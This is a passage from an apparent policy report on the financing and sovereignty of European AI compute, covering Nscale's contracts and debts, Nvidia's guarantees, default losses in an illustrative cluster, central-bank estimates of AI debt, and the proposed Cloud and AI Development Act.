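| Chips and equipment in Texas and North Carolina | About $3 billion | Lenders to two loans with investment-grade ratings |
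| Convertible financing | Over $3 billion | Nvidia ($2 billion) and other investors |

These add up to more than $8 billion, so Nscale had probably not drawn all of it by the end of September.

Nscale's income is still small. The company expects to report revenue of $307.5 million for the first nine months of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and a net loss of $1.69 billion, or about $5.50 for every dollar of revenue. A net loss can include accounting charges that use no cash, but in the first half of the year Nscale also spent more on delivering its services ($189.6 million before depreciation) than it earned from them ($140.6 million), according to *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026).

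### Why a signed contract is not yet income

Nscale's case to investors rests on what customers have promised to pay later. By November it had $105.8 billion of active and signed contracts, but only $6.4 billion, or 6%, was active. Before it can bill for the rest, Nscale must raise the money, put up the building, connect the power and install the chips. The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* made the same point when the contract total was about half as large, comparing that total with 2025 revenue of roughly $33 million.

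Contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic made up as much as $88.4 billion of the $103.4 billion total that Nscale reported for the end of August. Anthropic's contract, worth up to $44.6 billion over six years, is for the Monarch campus in West Virginia. Anthropic can end it if Nscale fails to raise the money or to get the site running on time, according to Eastmoney's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), a Chinese summary of press reports. Losing that contract would reduce Nscale's total by more than two fifths.

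The lenders want a firm contract before they lend, but the customer can leave if the loan is late, so each side can reasonably wait for the other. Nscale said in its September filing that nobody had yet committed financing for the Anthropic agreements.

Nscale needs at least $30 billion in debt and equity for Anthropic's first building. The contract would bring in at most $7.4 billion a year. If Nscale borrowed 90% of the $30 billion at 8% and repaid it in equal payments over the six years, it would owe about $5.8 billion a year. If running costs took a fifth of revenue, as they do in the illustrative cluster, the remaining revenue would be about 1.02 times the debt payments, below the coverage ratio of 1.15 that Nebius's lenders require. Nscale could raise the ratio by repaying the building's part of the debt over a longer period or by selling more shares.

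### Loughton, Norway and West Virginia

Microsoft has left two of Nscale's projects in 2026. It signed a letter of intent for the West Virginia site in March but withdrew during the summer, before Anthropic took its place, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. In October it also cancelled the AI supercomputer planned for Loughton, north-east of London, where the grid connection was running late (Wheatley, 2026, *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*).

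If a customer leaves before construction, the direct losses are limited. Nscale's shareholders lose what the company has spent on land, design and lawyers, and Britain loses a machine it had expected to host. If the customer leaves after the chips have arrived, lenders could lose money too. Grid delays are a particular problem because neither the builder nor its bank controls them. Chips bought too long before the site has power lose value in a warehouse while the loan accrues interest.

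Nscale has also had trouble building in Norway, according to Eastmoney's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026). If those problems affected the Narvik campus, Norwegian taxpayers would share the risk through Export Finance Norway. The Narvik lenders have described, but not promised, another $790 million that could pay for a further 115 megawatts. They can withhold it if the first part goes badly.

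In West Virginia, the plan is for Nvidia to take on some of the lenders' risk. In October, it was in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of debt for the first building, which would draw 460 megawatts, according to *Huang told Nscale to 'try less sleep'* (Dina, 2026). Unlike the guarantees described earlier, which covered the value of chips after a default, this one would cover the building. If Nscale fell behind on its construction payments, Nvidia would take temporary control of the site and help look for a buyer and a tenant.

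Nvidia has good commercial reasons to agree to the guarantee. The campus and its power plant would cost about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips. But Nvidia is also Nscale's shareholder, supplier and largest known convertible investor, and it owns a stake in Anthropic. If the project failed, Nvidia would lose in each of these roles and also have to pay on the guarantee. Its support became less certain on 12 November, when Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive. Investors expect the company to make fewer such deals without him.

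Nscale had hoped to raise money by listing its shares in 2026. On 10 November, Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026) relayed the first report of a possible delay, which Reuters could not confirm. By early December, Nscale was aiming for the first quarter of 2027, most likely March. Its managers had wanted a valuation of more than $30 billion, but investors suggested $16–19 billion, not far above the $14.6 billion valuation at which it had raised money in March 2026.

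The lower price matters to lenders because shareholders' money protects them. To raise $5 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, Nscale would have to sell 14% of the enlarged company. At $16 billion it would have to sell 24%, and the existing owners might prefer to borrow more instead. Nscale previously said its resources would last at least twelve months, then said in November it would need additional funding in 2027. It has slowed hiring until the listing.

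### Who loses, and in what order

Suppose the illustrative cluster project pays its lenders for three years, then loses its main customer and defaults. It still owes €402 million to the lenders, €30 million to suppliers such as the power company and the landlord, and €20 million of computing time to customers who paid in advance. The lenders take over the company that owns the chips and sell the working cluster for €250 million.

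| | Invested or owed | No guarantee | Full guarantee | Cash sweep, no guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | €100 million invested | Lose the company, after withdrawing €165 million | Lose the company, after withdrawing €165 million | Lose the company, after withdrawing nothing |
| Guarantor | Nothing | Pays nothing | Pays €152 million | Pays nothing |
| Lenders | €402 million, or €223 million after the sweep | Recover €250 million | Recover €402 million | Recover €223 million |
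| Suppliers and prepaid customers | €50 million | Recover nothing | Recover nothing | Recover €27 million |

Shareholders are last in line for the sale money, so they get nothing from it. Yet if they withdrew the surplus of €55 million each year, they have still made a profit of €65 million on the project. If the lenders had instead insisted on a cash sweep, the debt after three years would be only €223 million, and the sale would repay the lenders in full and leave something for the suppliers. A covenant on withdrawals can therefore matter more than the size of the owners' original stake.

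If there is a *guarantor*, it pays next. When the guarantor is the borrower's parent, as with CoreWeave's May loan, the guarantee is weakest just when lenders need it, because the collapse in rents that caused one cluster to fail will also have hurt the parent's other clusters. An outside guarantor such as Nvidia is stronger but has a similar problem, since it sells fewer chips in the same slump.

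Without a guarantee, the *lenders* lose €152 million, 38% of what they were owed. This is the largest loss in the table, even though they have the first claim on the chips. They may also delay recognizing the loss. A bank that gives the company another year avoids a forced sale in a bad market, but recovers less if rents keep falling.

*Suppliers* are owed far less than the lenders and usually recover a smaller share of what they are owed, because they have no claim on the chips. Some can bargain. For example, a landlord who controls the cooling and power supply can ask a new operator to pay the old bills before it switches anything back on. A chip maker paid on delivery loses only future orders, but one that lent its customer the purchase price must claim repayment alongside the other creditors.

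Customers may lose more from the interruption than from any lost deposit, especially if, like hospitals, they cannot wait for a replacement. Lenders will want to keep the machine running, but they may cancel contracts that pay too little. The companies that bought five years of Mistral's future capacity would have to buy it again at the market price.

The *host state* loses tax revenue and is left with a half-used grid connection that other firms wanted. It may also be a lender, as Norway is at Narvik and France is, through Bpifrance, at Bruyères-le-Châtel. In such cases the taxpayer's loss is part of the lenders' €152 million and occurs even without a government rescue.

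### Where public money would enter

A public purchase commitment helps before a default by adding to the cluster's income, but after a default it could also send public money to the lenders. The EU and its member states would pay the illustrative cluster €68 million a year for about 27 million accelerator-hours. If rents had fallen by 20% a year, the market price would be only €1.28 an hour by the fourth year, and the public would be paying €33 million a year more than the time was worth. A buyer would offer more for a cluster that came with such a contract, and the extra would go to the lenders. Taxpayers would thus bear part of the loss, even though they received every hour they had ordered.

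At a gigafactory, the public governance body could limit this by demanding a lower price in return for approving the new owner. That would work only if the public buyers were willing to let the cluster stand idle during negotiations.

A government that wanted to save the illustrative cluster could repay the lenders' €402 million or buy the machine for €250 million. If the chips ran for two more years with 80% of their hours in use, repaying the lenders would cost €1.93 per chip-hour used and buying the machine would cost €1.39, including operating costs. Both would be cheaper than renting if the market rate were still €2.50, but neither would be if it had dropped to €1.28. The public would get the same machine either way, so the additional €152 million would benefit only the lenders.

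A much cheaper option is to keep the machine running while the lenders look for a buyer. Operating costs of €70 million a year come to about €6 million a month, which a government could lend each month for three months on condition that it is repaid first from the sale. Hospitals and other essential users would have time to move their work elsewhere. Rescues of failing companies normally need the European Commission's approval under state-aid rules, which is another reason to plan for temporary operation in advance.

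### What central banks have counted

Losses from one cluster matter to the wider economy if many clusters fail together, and nobody knows exactly how much debt there is. Hyperscalers promise to rent data centres and chips from other companies, which borrow against those promises. Under American accounting rules, a tenant records a lease on its balance sheet only when the asset goes into use, so until then the debt appears on the books of the companies that borrowed.

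In *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability*, Puga and five colleagues at the European Central Bank (2026) used the filings of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic to estimate these promises at more than $4 trillion as of mid-2026. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that this is well above the liabilities on the eight companies' balance sheets. The day before, the US Federal Reserve had published its own count of over $3 trillion at seven companies. That count included leases that have yet to start, take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees.

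Neither total is a forecast of losses. Most of the money will fall due over many years, and the companies expect to earn something from what they rent. The ECB's sample may also include the same computing more than once, because Anthropic buys it from Amazon, which buys chips from Nvidia. But even if all goes well, the commitments will become recorded debt as the buildings open. If earnings disappoint at the same time, the companies will look more indebted just as investors grow nervous, and rating agencies may downgrade them.

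Data-centre financing is compared with 2008 because a hyperscaler could decide to support a vehicle that its contract allowed it to abandon. The American bank Citigroup made a similar decision in December 2007, when it took onto its books $49 billion of assets from investment vehicles it had set up to keep them off. It wanted to avoid downgrades and forced sales. Bond investors already seem to doubt some of the ratings on data-centre debt. The bonds for Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana were rated A+, comfortably investment grade, but yielded 6.58%. Blue Owl owns 80% of the venture that built Hyperion, and its funds also helped lead Nscale's European loan.

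By contrast, ECB President Lagarde (2026) told two members of the European Parliament in early November that the euro area's exposure to AI-related debt "remains low for now". She expected a shock to arrive mainly through falling share prices and nervous investors. It could start with a cheap open-source model that undercut the leading developers, or with a shortage of energy, chips or grid connections.

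### Banks, funds and insurers

*Banks* have lent modest sums directly to the European builders. The loans to Mistral, to Nebius and for Narvik total about $2.4 billion, and more than a dozen institutions have arranged or provided them. If all three projects failed and the lenders lost 38% of what they lent, as in the illustrative default, their combined loss would be about $900 million, which would not endanger any large bank.

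Banks' indirect exposure is harder to trace because they also lend to the funds that lend to AI projects. The ECB warns that even banks without material AI exposure could suffer through these links. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* put the exposure of American and European banks to hedge funds, private credit and other non-banks at about $4.5 trillion. Only a small part of that concerns AI, but a bank may not know which part. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the technology companies, mostly as debt. The BIS has since warned that non-bank lenders may lend less when market conditions worsen.

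*Private credit funds* collect money from investors such as pension funds and insurers and lend it to companies. They often limit how much investors can withdraw at once, because their loans run for years and are hard to sell quickly. In the first quarter of 2026, unusually large withdrawal requests tested those limits at American funds, according to the slides for the ECB's May *Financial Stability Review* (2026). Investors who need cash but cannot withdraw it from such a fund have to sell other assets, typically shares or bonds unrelated to AI.

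An ECB simulation of a severe global shock to private credit found that euro area institutions would suffer "limited" direct losses, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. The broader effects were larger, above all for insurers and pension funds, which hold shares and bonds that would fall in price at the same time as their stakes in private credit funds. They don't face sudden withdrawals as banks do, so they can usually wait for prices to recover, but savers whose pensions depend directly on the investments may retire before that happens.

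Bond funds can lose money without any default. A seven-year bond loses roughly 6% of its price when the interest rate investors demand rises by one percentage point. American technology companies have been selling large amounts of bonds in euros, so European funds now bear more of this risk. Lagarde reported only small, temporary effects so far on similar companies' borrowing, and no significant effect on government bonds. She expected AI companies to sell far more bonds in the next few years.

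Protections against risks across the financial system are less developed for non-bank lenders than for banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026). Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, wants Europe to have more market-based finance so that riskier young companies can raise money, but he says this will require new rules, according to Dow Jones' *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026).

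### The autumn 2026 sell-off

A fall in share prices partly tested the system in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American index, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. They also thought the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections might slow data-centre construction, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). The main index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

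The fall was large partly because expectations had been so high. By Lagarde's account, analysts expected earnings per share at the big American technology companies to grow by around 45% a year for the next three to five years. At that rate, profits would triple in three years and rise more than sixfold in five, so a company could do very well and still fall short. The ECB also regards a wave of very large share sales as a possible sign that a boom is nearing its end, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026).

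Lower share prices make it more expensive for builders to raise money, even before anyone has missed a payment. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius fell sharply in November. Buyers of convertible notes like Nebius's accept low interest rates only while they expect the shares to rise. Nscale lost its listing for the year, and with it easier access to loans, because lenders are more willing to lend to listed companies. A stock-market fall can therefore make refinancing difficult even for a company whose machines are fully used.

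### The telecoms bust

The closest precedent is probably the collapse of telecoms companies around 2000. In the late 1990s they borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, expecting internet traffic to grow even faster than it did. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers the money to buy their products, much as Nvidia now supports some of the companies that buy its chips. When the customers failed, the equipment makers lost both the loans and the orders.

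The cables stayed in use after the companies that laid them failed. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with debts of about $12 billion. The following year, an investor from Singapore bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, and the network kept carrying traffic. Because the new owner had paid so little, it could make money at prices that would have ruined the old one. Shareholders and lenders had in effect paid for cheap internet connections that other people used for decades.

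Chips from a failed project are less useful to later owners than fibre is. Engineers can multiply the capacity of an old cable by changing the equipment at its ends, but they cannot do the same for an old accelerator. Whoever bought a failed cluster would get perhaps three to five more years of useful work from it. The building, power supply and grid connection last longer. In West Virginia these would account for about $24 billion of the $71 billion, so if the campus failed, roughly a third of the money would have bought assets comparable to fibre.

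The telecoms bust also shows that European states treat companies they consider essential differently from others. KPNQwest, a Dutch network operator, went bankrupt in May 2002, and a large part of its network went dark that July. France Télécom, which was majority-owned by the French state, owed about €70 billion at its worst. The state offered it a €9 billion loan in December 2002. The company never used the loan, but in 2003 it sold €15 billion of new shares, and the state bought €9 billion of them.

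No AI cluster in Europe yet matters as much as a national telephone company did. That could change if hospitals, tax offices and police forces came to depend on one operator, because a government could then hardly let it close. Lenders who expected a rescue would charge lower interest and scrutinise the operator less. Governments therefore have reason to spread public work over several suppliers before any of them gets into trouble.

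### The case that the risk is contained

Europe could probably absorb the failure of several AI builders. The European loans are small relative to the size of the banks that made them. Euro area banks have also spent a decade building up capital and liquidity, as the ECB observed in May, and their profits have improved. Borrowers must repay most chip loans within about five years, so the possible loss shrinks quickly. The strongest tenants could pay their rent for a long time out of other income. The stock market also roughly held its level for a month after the crash of 5 November. On 4 December the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, only slightly below its close after the crash, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

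However, this test lasted only a month and covered only share prices. No large AI borrower had to refinance its debt in a closed market during those weeks. Loans that depend on customers renewing their contracts mostly come under strain towards the end of the decade.

A more serious weakness in the argument is that Europe's exposure is low because Europe has built so little. Europe would need about 55 gigawatts by 2031 to reach 15% of the world's compute, on the projections given earlier. If private companies built all of it with as much debt per megawatt as Mistral took on, they would borrow about $1 trillion, more than 400 times the three European bank loans combined. Lagarde argues that joining up Europe's capital markets would help direct savings into AI infrastructure, among other things. If that happened, European pension funds and insurers would hold far more of the debt than they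 do now.

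## How much control Europe gains when a few firms supply the machines

If European builders borrowed a trillion dollars for AI supercomputers, much of the money would go to suppliers outside Europe. A European company may own a cluster in Frankfurt and still depend on an American chip designer, a Taiwanese factory and Korean memory. How much control Europe gains from the machines depends on which supplier or government it is worried about.

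### From chip design to tenant

| Layer | Main suppliers | European alternative | How hard it is to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, with AMD as the main rival | None at this scale | Possible between the two, at a cost |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC in Taiwan | None for the most advanced chips | Out of the buyer's hands |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | None | Out of the buyer's hands |
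| Networking | Nvidia | Bull, Nokia | Possible when ordering a new machine |
| Programming software | Nvidia's CUDA | Open-source tools that run on several makers' chips | Hard for code tuned to one chip |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | OVHcloud, Scaleway and others | Hard for established customers |
| Tenants of data-centre space | The same three companies | Neoclouds and smaller cloud firms | Possible when a lease ends |

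A European who buys from AMD instead of Nvidia still depends on the same factories, because TSMC makes the most advanced chips for both. TSMC is building a plant in Dresden, but it will make older kinds of chips, mainly for cars and industrial equipment.

Switching between Nvidia and AMD is mostly a software problem. Engineers have written code in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, for almost twenty years. Common open-source tools also run on AMD's chips, so an ordinary model moves fairly easily. Code tuned by hand for Nvidia needs rewriting and testing, and the user pays for extra chip-hours until it runs well. Mujtaba reported that the 35 European supercomputers Nvidia and its partners announced in June 2026 use Nvidia's networking and software as well as its chips. Their users will therefore add to the code that is hard to move.

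Europe has lost the most ground in cloud services. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanies a proposed law on cloud and AI, puts European providers' share of their home market at 29% in 2017 and 15% in 2022, with little change since. The two largest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have about 2% each. Worldwide, Amazon had 32% of the market in the second quarter of 2024, Microsoft 23% and Google 12%. These figures cover cloud services in general and don't separate out AI computing.

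Customers find it hard to leave the leading cloud providers, which charge "egress fees" for moving data out and use their own data formats. Amazon and Microsoft each offer over 200 services, compared with about 80 at OVHcloud or Scaleway, so a customer who leaves may need several new suppliers. Staff skills also make switching harder, since more than a million people hold Amazon's cloud certificates. Start-ups often begin on free credits, worth up to $200,000 over two years at Google. The Commission cites one study that found European prices five to ten times lower than the market leaders'. The cheaper services probably leave out much of what the leaders' customers are paying for. Otherwise, switching would have to be extremely difficult for customers to stay at those prices.

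The EU's Data Act now gives customers a right to switch providers, but their staff would still need retraining. A company that only rents bare accelerators can switch much more easily, because it can copy its model and data to another cluster.

Owning the servers does not remove dependence on software either. VMware makes programs that divide one physical server into several virtual ones. After the American company Broadcom bought VMware, users reported price increases of 800% to 1,500%, including many who ran the software on their own machines.

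### Nvidia as supplier, investor and guarantor

Nvidia also helps to finance the machines it supplies. It holds $99 billion in shares of companies that buy its chips. Shane Burke and Phoebe Liu of the technology news site The Information examined its accounts up to the July 2026 quarter and found up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments to support new data centres, according to Dina's *Huang: neocloud demand is ‘off the charts’* (2026). In some cases Nvidia has promised to pay the landlord if a tenant defaults. In others it has promised to buy computing capacity, which can make it the buyer of last resort. It has also invested, or agreed to invest, more than $7 billion directly in AI cloud companies.

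The $164.5 billion is a maximum, and Nvidia will pay much less if its customers do well. But that maximum is more than fourteen times the most that the EU and its member states might spend on the gigafactories. In practice, a chip supplier has far more influence than the EU over which data centres lenders will finance.

The guarantees work by substituting a strong company's credit for a weak borrower's. In July 2026 Nvidia was in talks to guarantee about $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a campus in Ohio (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). OpenAI has no investment-grade rating, so lenders would base the interest rate on Nvidia's credit instead. Michael Burry, an investor who was betting against Nvidia's shares, commented "around and around we go". Nvidia also discussed a similar but smaller guarantee for Nscale in West Virginia.

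The guarantees Nvidia has already signed remain binding even if its management changes. But a European builder whose plan depends on a new guarantee in 2028 cannot count on getting one, because Nvidia's managers may view these deals differently by then.

### How circular financing can hide weak demand

Suppose €600 million of the illustrative cluster's €1,000 million goes to the chip supplier, and €420 million of that is gross profit. Suppose the supplier also provides the owners' entire €100 million stake. If the cluster fails and the shares become worthless, the supplier is still €320 million ahead, whereas an outside investor would have lost the full €100 million. A supplier can therefore sensibly back a cluster that an independent investor would refuse. Such backing gets machines built sooner, which benefits everyone if customers arrive a year later.

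But the same support can make a half-empty machine look busy. Suppose independent customers buy only 40% of the hours at €2.50, and the supplier, which in this example owns no shares, has promised to buy another 40% at the same price. Outsiders see a cluster with 80% of its hours sold and a coverage ratio of 1.24. Without the supplier's purchases, the ratio would be 0.47. The apparent success may lead other builders to order chips of their own.

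The supplier's purchases of computing time cost €175 million a year, which uses up its gross profit on the sale in less than two and a half years unless it needs the computing time itself. If it then stops buying, the lenders discover the weak demand with about half of the loan still outstanding.

A lender can protect itself by calculating a borrower's debt coverage without any income from the supplier or from companies the supplier finances. EuroHPC could ask gigafactory bidders for the same figure.

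Rental chips sold out in mid-2026, and a young neocloud with plenty of customers may still need a guarantee because it has no credit history. Nvidia's support therefore does not show that a company lacks customers. Firmus, an Australian neocloud, is a case where it is hard to tell whether customers or only financing is lacking. It withdrew a share listing of up to $5.5 billion in October 2026 after investors hesitated, and Nvidia then discussed investing hundreds of millions of dollars, Dina reports. John Pearce, who manages investments for a large Australian pension fund, liked the company's story but not its valuation, which leaves open whether people want Firmus's computing time.

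In August 2026, Nvidia formed partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise over $500 billion from other investors for AI infrastructure. Aliperto (2026), in *AI factory, Nvidia si allea coi fondi per mobilitare 500 miliardi*, describes this as an attempt to rebut accusations of circular financing. The attempt will succeed only if the funds bear the losses when a project fails. If Nvidia guarantees the funds' loans, the funds have little more reason than Nvidia to question demand.

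### Hyperscalers as tenants

European landlords with new data centres are similarly tempted to rely on one strong partner. The European Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for 65% of the demand for data-centre space in Europe by 2028. Landlords like leasing to these hyperscalers because it earns their money back sooner, and the companies often sign before the building is finished.

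Smaller tenants compete for what remains. Only 7.4% of the space in Europe's main data-centre markets was vacant when the Commission made its assessment. The average asking price for a 100-kilowatt lease has risen by 51% since 2022, and that is not enough power to run one of Colosseum's 72-GPU cabinets at full power. European cloud firms cannot easily outbid their rivals or build their own data centres. Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, while OVHcloud's capital spending for its whole 2025 financial year was €361 million.

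Europe can therefore add a lot of capacity without giving European providers much more of it. At the shares expected for 2028, the three hyperscalers would take 650 of every 1,000 megawatts leased, leaving 350 for all other tenants. European companies would still use much of the 650, but as the hyperscalers' customers.

The lease also determines what stays in Europe after a dispute. If the hyperscaler leaves, it can take its chips. A new European tenant would then need to buy its own, possibly while the same dispute makes them hard to get. A government that wants to keep more than the building could require landlords in subsidised projects to reserve some of the space for smaller providers, although banks would probably lend those landlords less.

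### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission's main answer to this dependence is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which it proposed on 3 June 2026. The act would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services and specify which level public bodies must buy.

| Level | Main requirements | Could an American-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company established in the EU, with its equipment and customer data there | Yes |
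| 2 | An independent audit, staff in the EU, and measures that prevent foreign access to data or disruption of the service | Only if auditors accept those measures |
| 3 | No foreign control, and staff who are EU citizens | Only if the Commission approves its home country |
| 4 | No foreign control, plus effective control over critical software and its suppliers | No |

Providers assess themselves for level 1. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* gives the fuller description of level 4. William Fry, another law firm, observes that whether a provider can meet the obligations depends more on its corporate structure and home jurisdiction than on its engineering.

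Level 2 will probably cause the most argument. It requires a foreign-owned provider to show that its home government cannot access customers' data or force the provider to apply sanctions. A Microsoft representative told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach the American authorities. A strict auditor would refuse certification on that basis, while a lenient one might accept encryption, a separate European subsidiary and a promise to resist government demands in court.

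For level 3, the Commission could approve a foreign country only if, among other things, that country has no measures to compel a provider to disrupt its service or apply sanctions that Europe does not recognise. The United States does not seem to qualify under the current text. An American company could instead license its software to a provider that Europeans control. France already accepts such joint ventures for sensitive public data. They offer better protection against an order to hand over data, but they still need software updates from America.

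None of the four levels has criteria for chips. The annex with the criteria states that hardware is "outside of the scope", so a service running entirely on Nvidia accelerators could reach level 4. The rule on European-made hardware that newspapers reported in June is weak. Public buyers of innovative services would have to give some credit for European components, but that credit must be "ancillary and not decisive" in choosing the winner. A separate annex lists AI servers with European semiconductors as a research goal but sets no date.

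Member states would have a year from the act's entry into force to decide which public activities matter for public order, in fields such as defence, justice and health. Those activities would need level 2, 3 or 4, and an authority that had to change provider would have at most twelve months. Other public bodies would need only level 1. Any of them could claim an exception if no reasonable alternative existed, if a recent tender had failed or if the cost was disproportionate. Private companies could do their own assessments, and the Commission could make these compulsory for critical sectors.

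Critics fault the proposal for opposite reasons. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), which Zuzanna Warso wrote with Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam, finds it more likely to preserve the status quo, partly because it treats dependence as an information-security risk. A town council outside the public-order category could keep its American supplier after completing some paperwork. ICLE's *Europe’s Sovereignty Stack*, from an American research centre, objects that the highest levels aim for an insulation from foreign chips, models, software and finance that Europe cannot realistically achieve. This objection doesn't apply to chips, which the levels don't cover, but it is stronger on software, where few European providers match what a hyperscaler offers.

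The act is not yet law. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that on 11 November 2026 members of the European Parliament called for greater European control over essential technologies. A week later, a briefing by Marcelin of the European Parliament's research service still listed the act as legislation in progress. The briefing reported support from several European groups and complaints of discrimination from mostly non-European ones. If the act entered into force at the end of 2027, the assessments would be due a year later, and some authorities might not finish moving until the end of 2029.

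### What American law can reach

American law can affect a European machine in three ways, and owning the machine helps more against some than others.

American *export controls* restrict the sale of advanced chips, including those that TSMC makes outside the US with American technology. In January 2025 the US government published a rule that would have let 18 partners buy freely while capping sales to most other countries. Finland, France and Germany were among the 18, but Poland, Estonia and Czechia were not. The next administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. An American decision could therefore divide the EU's single market for compute, and may be reversed in less time than it takes to build a data centre.

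*Data-access orders* can reach data stored in Europe if the provider is subject to American law. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the American government require American providers to help it monitor foreigners abroad. Under the CLOUD Act, American courts can order a provider to hand over data in a criminal case wherever the data is stored. The Commission notes that this law can also apply to a foreign company with enough business in the United States. Nebius and Nscale are European but have American projects, so renting from them does not fully remove the risk. Level 2 of the proposed act tries to address this by requiring a European parent to separate itself from its foreign subsidiaries.

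Sanctions can cut a customer off from a service. The Commission cites the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, who lost a service after the United States sanctioned him. Encryption can keep data from a foreign court if only the customer holds the key, but it cannot restore access to a closed account.

| American measure | Public machine with American chips | European neocloud with American sites | American hyperscaler in Europe |
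|---|---|---|---|
| Export ban | Keeps running, but gets no new chips | The same | The same, if the ban covers its European sites |
| Data order | Difficult to enforce | Possible | Possible |
| Sanctions on a user | Can usually keep serving the user | Has its American business to lose | Must stop serving the user |

A European provider can also come under American ownership. The American company Kyndryl planned to take over Solvinity, a Dutch cloud firm that runs part of the system through which 16.5 million people prove their identity to the tax office and other authorities. A customer who chose Solvinity because it was Dutch would then have an American supplier without having switched.

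### LUMI-AI

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu study control of AI compute across countries by asking where the machines are, which country's company runs the cloud, and which country's company designed the accelerators. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a global census of GPUs in public clouds, which found that a few countries host most of the advanced capacity. Countries in the "Compute North" have enough to develop AI, those in the "Compute South" can mainly run finished models, and those in the "Compute Desert" have no meaningful capacity. A European country can belong to the Compute North because an American company has put its newest chips there. The census also leaves out machines outside public clouds, such as Jupiter or Mistral's cluster, which are the ones Europeans control most.

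LUMI-AI, the public supercomputer planned for Kajaani in Finland, is a good test of how far up the supply chain a European buyer's control extends today. EuroHPC is paying half of the €387.8 million cost, and a consortium of Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland is paying the other half. The builder is Bull, which the French state bought from the technology company Atos in March 2026. Stanciuc reports that the machine should arrive in the second half of 2027 with about ten times the AI capacity of the existing LUMI.

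Bull supplies the warm-water cooling and the connections between the computers, both developed in France, and Nokia supplies the data-centre networking. Two American companies supply other main parts: AMD the accelerators and ordinary processors, and IBM the storage system. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes AMD's most advanced chips. So Europeans own, assemble, connect, cool and operate the machine, but the parts that do the calculations come from the same countries as Nvidia's.

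This gives Europe real protection against Nvidia. If Nvidia raised its prices or sent its scarce chips to bigger customers, LUMI-AI's users would be unaffected. Their code should also move to the new machine fairly easily, because the existing LUMI has AMD accelerators too and the Allen Institute has already trained a language model on it. Europe gains much less protection against the American government. AMD is subject to the same export rules as Nvidia, and the rules issued in January 2025 would have limited chip exports to half of the consortium's members.

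*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes sovereignty mainly as operational control, the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and act on them without relying too much on outsiders. LUMI-AI does well by that standard because Finnish staff can decide who uses it and no foreign parent company can order them to stop. State ownership of Bull also makes a takeover like the one planned for Solvinity unlikely without the French government's consent.

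LUMI-AI is an exception among Europe's new public machines because it won't use Nvidia chips. Those in Barcelona, Stuttgart and Linköping will, as will Italy's IT4LIA, which will have more than 8,000 of them. If EuroHPC wanted a second supplier to strengthen its bargaining position, it would have to divide its orders more evenly.

### What could change within five years

A cluster bought in 2027 will need new chips around 2032, so most owners will have only one or two chances to change supplier by then. Nobody can move the manufacture of advanced accelerators to Europe that quickly. Europe can realistically change only ownership, networking, software and cloud services.

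Private borrowers can put more machines under European ownership, as Mistral has done, but they are poorly placed to diversify their chips, because a company that needs Nvidia as an investor or guarantor is unlikely to order from AMD. Public customers have more freedom to diversify. The gigafactory contracts already call for European software by the fourth year, and the buyers could also reserve some purchases for a second chipmaker. Public owners can go furthest because they have no lender to satisfy, although their machines are small. They could give part of a machine to an experimental European chip that would ruin a borrower's coverage ratio.

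Organisations that rent computing power can act soonest. A hospital or ministry could keep a copy of its data with a second provider and practise moving to it once a year. That would protect it if one provider cut it off, though both providers probably use American chips.

Software that runs on two makers' chips would help all of them, and it need not cost much. For the illustrative cluster's owner, paying 50 engineers €100,000 each to spend a year adapting its code would cost €5 million. The owner would recover this if a credible threat to buy elsewhere won a 1% discount on €600 million of chips. The threat is weaker in a shortage, when the supplier can sell to someone else.

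### ASML and mutual dependence

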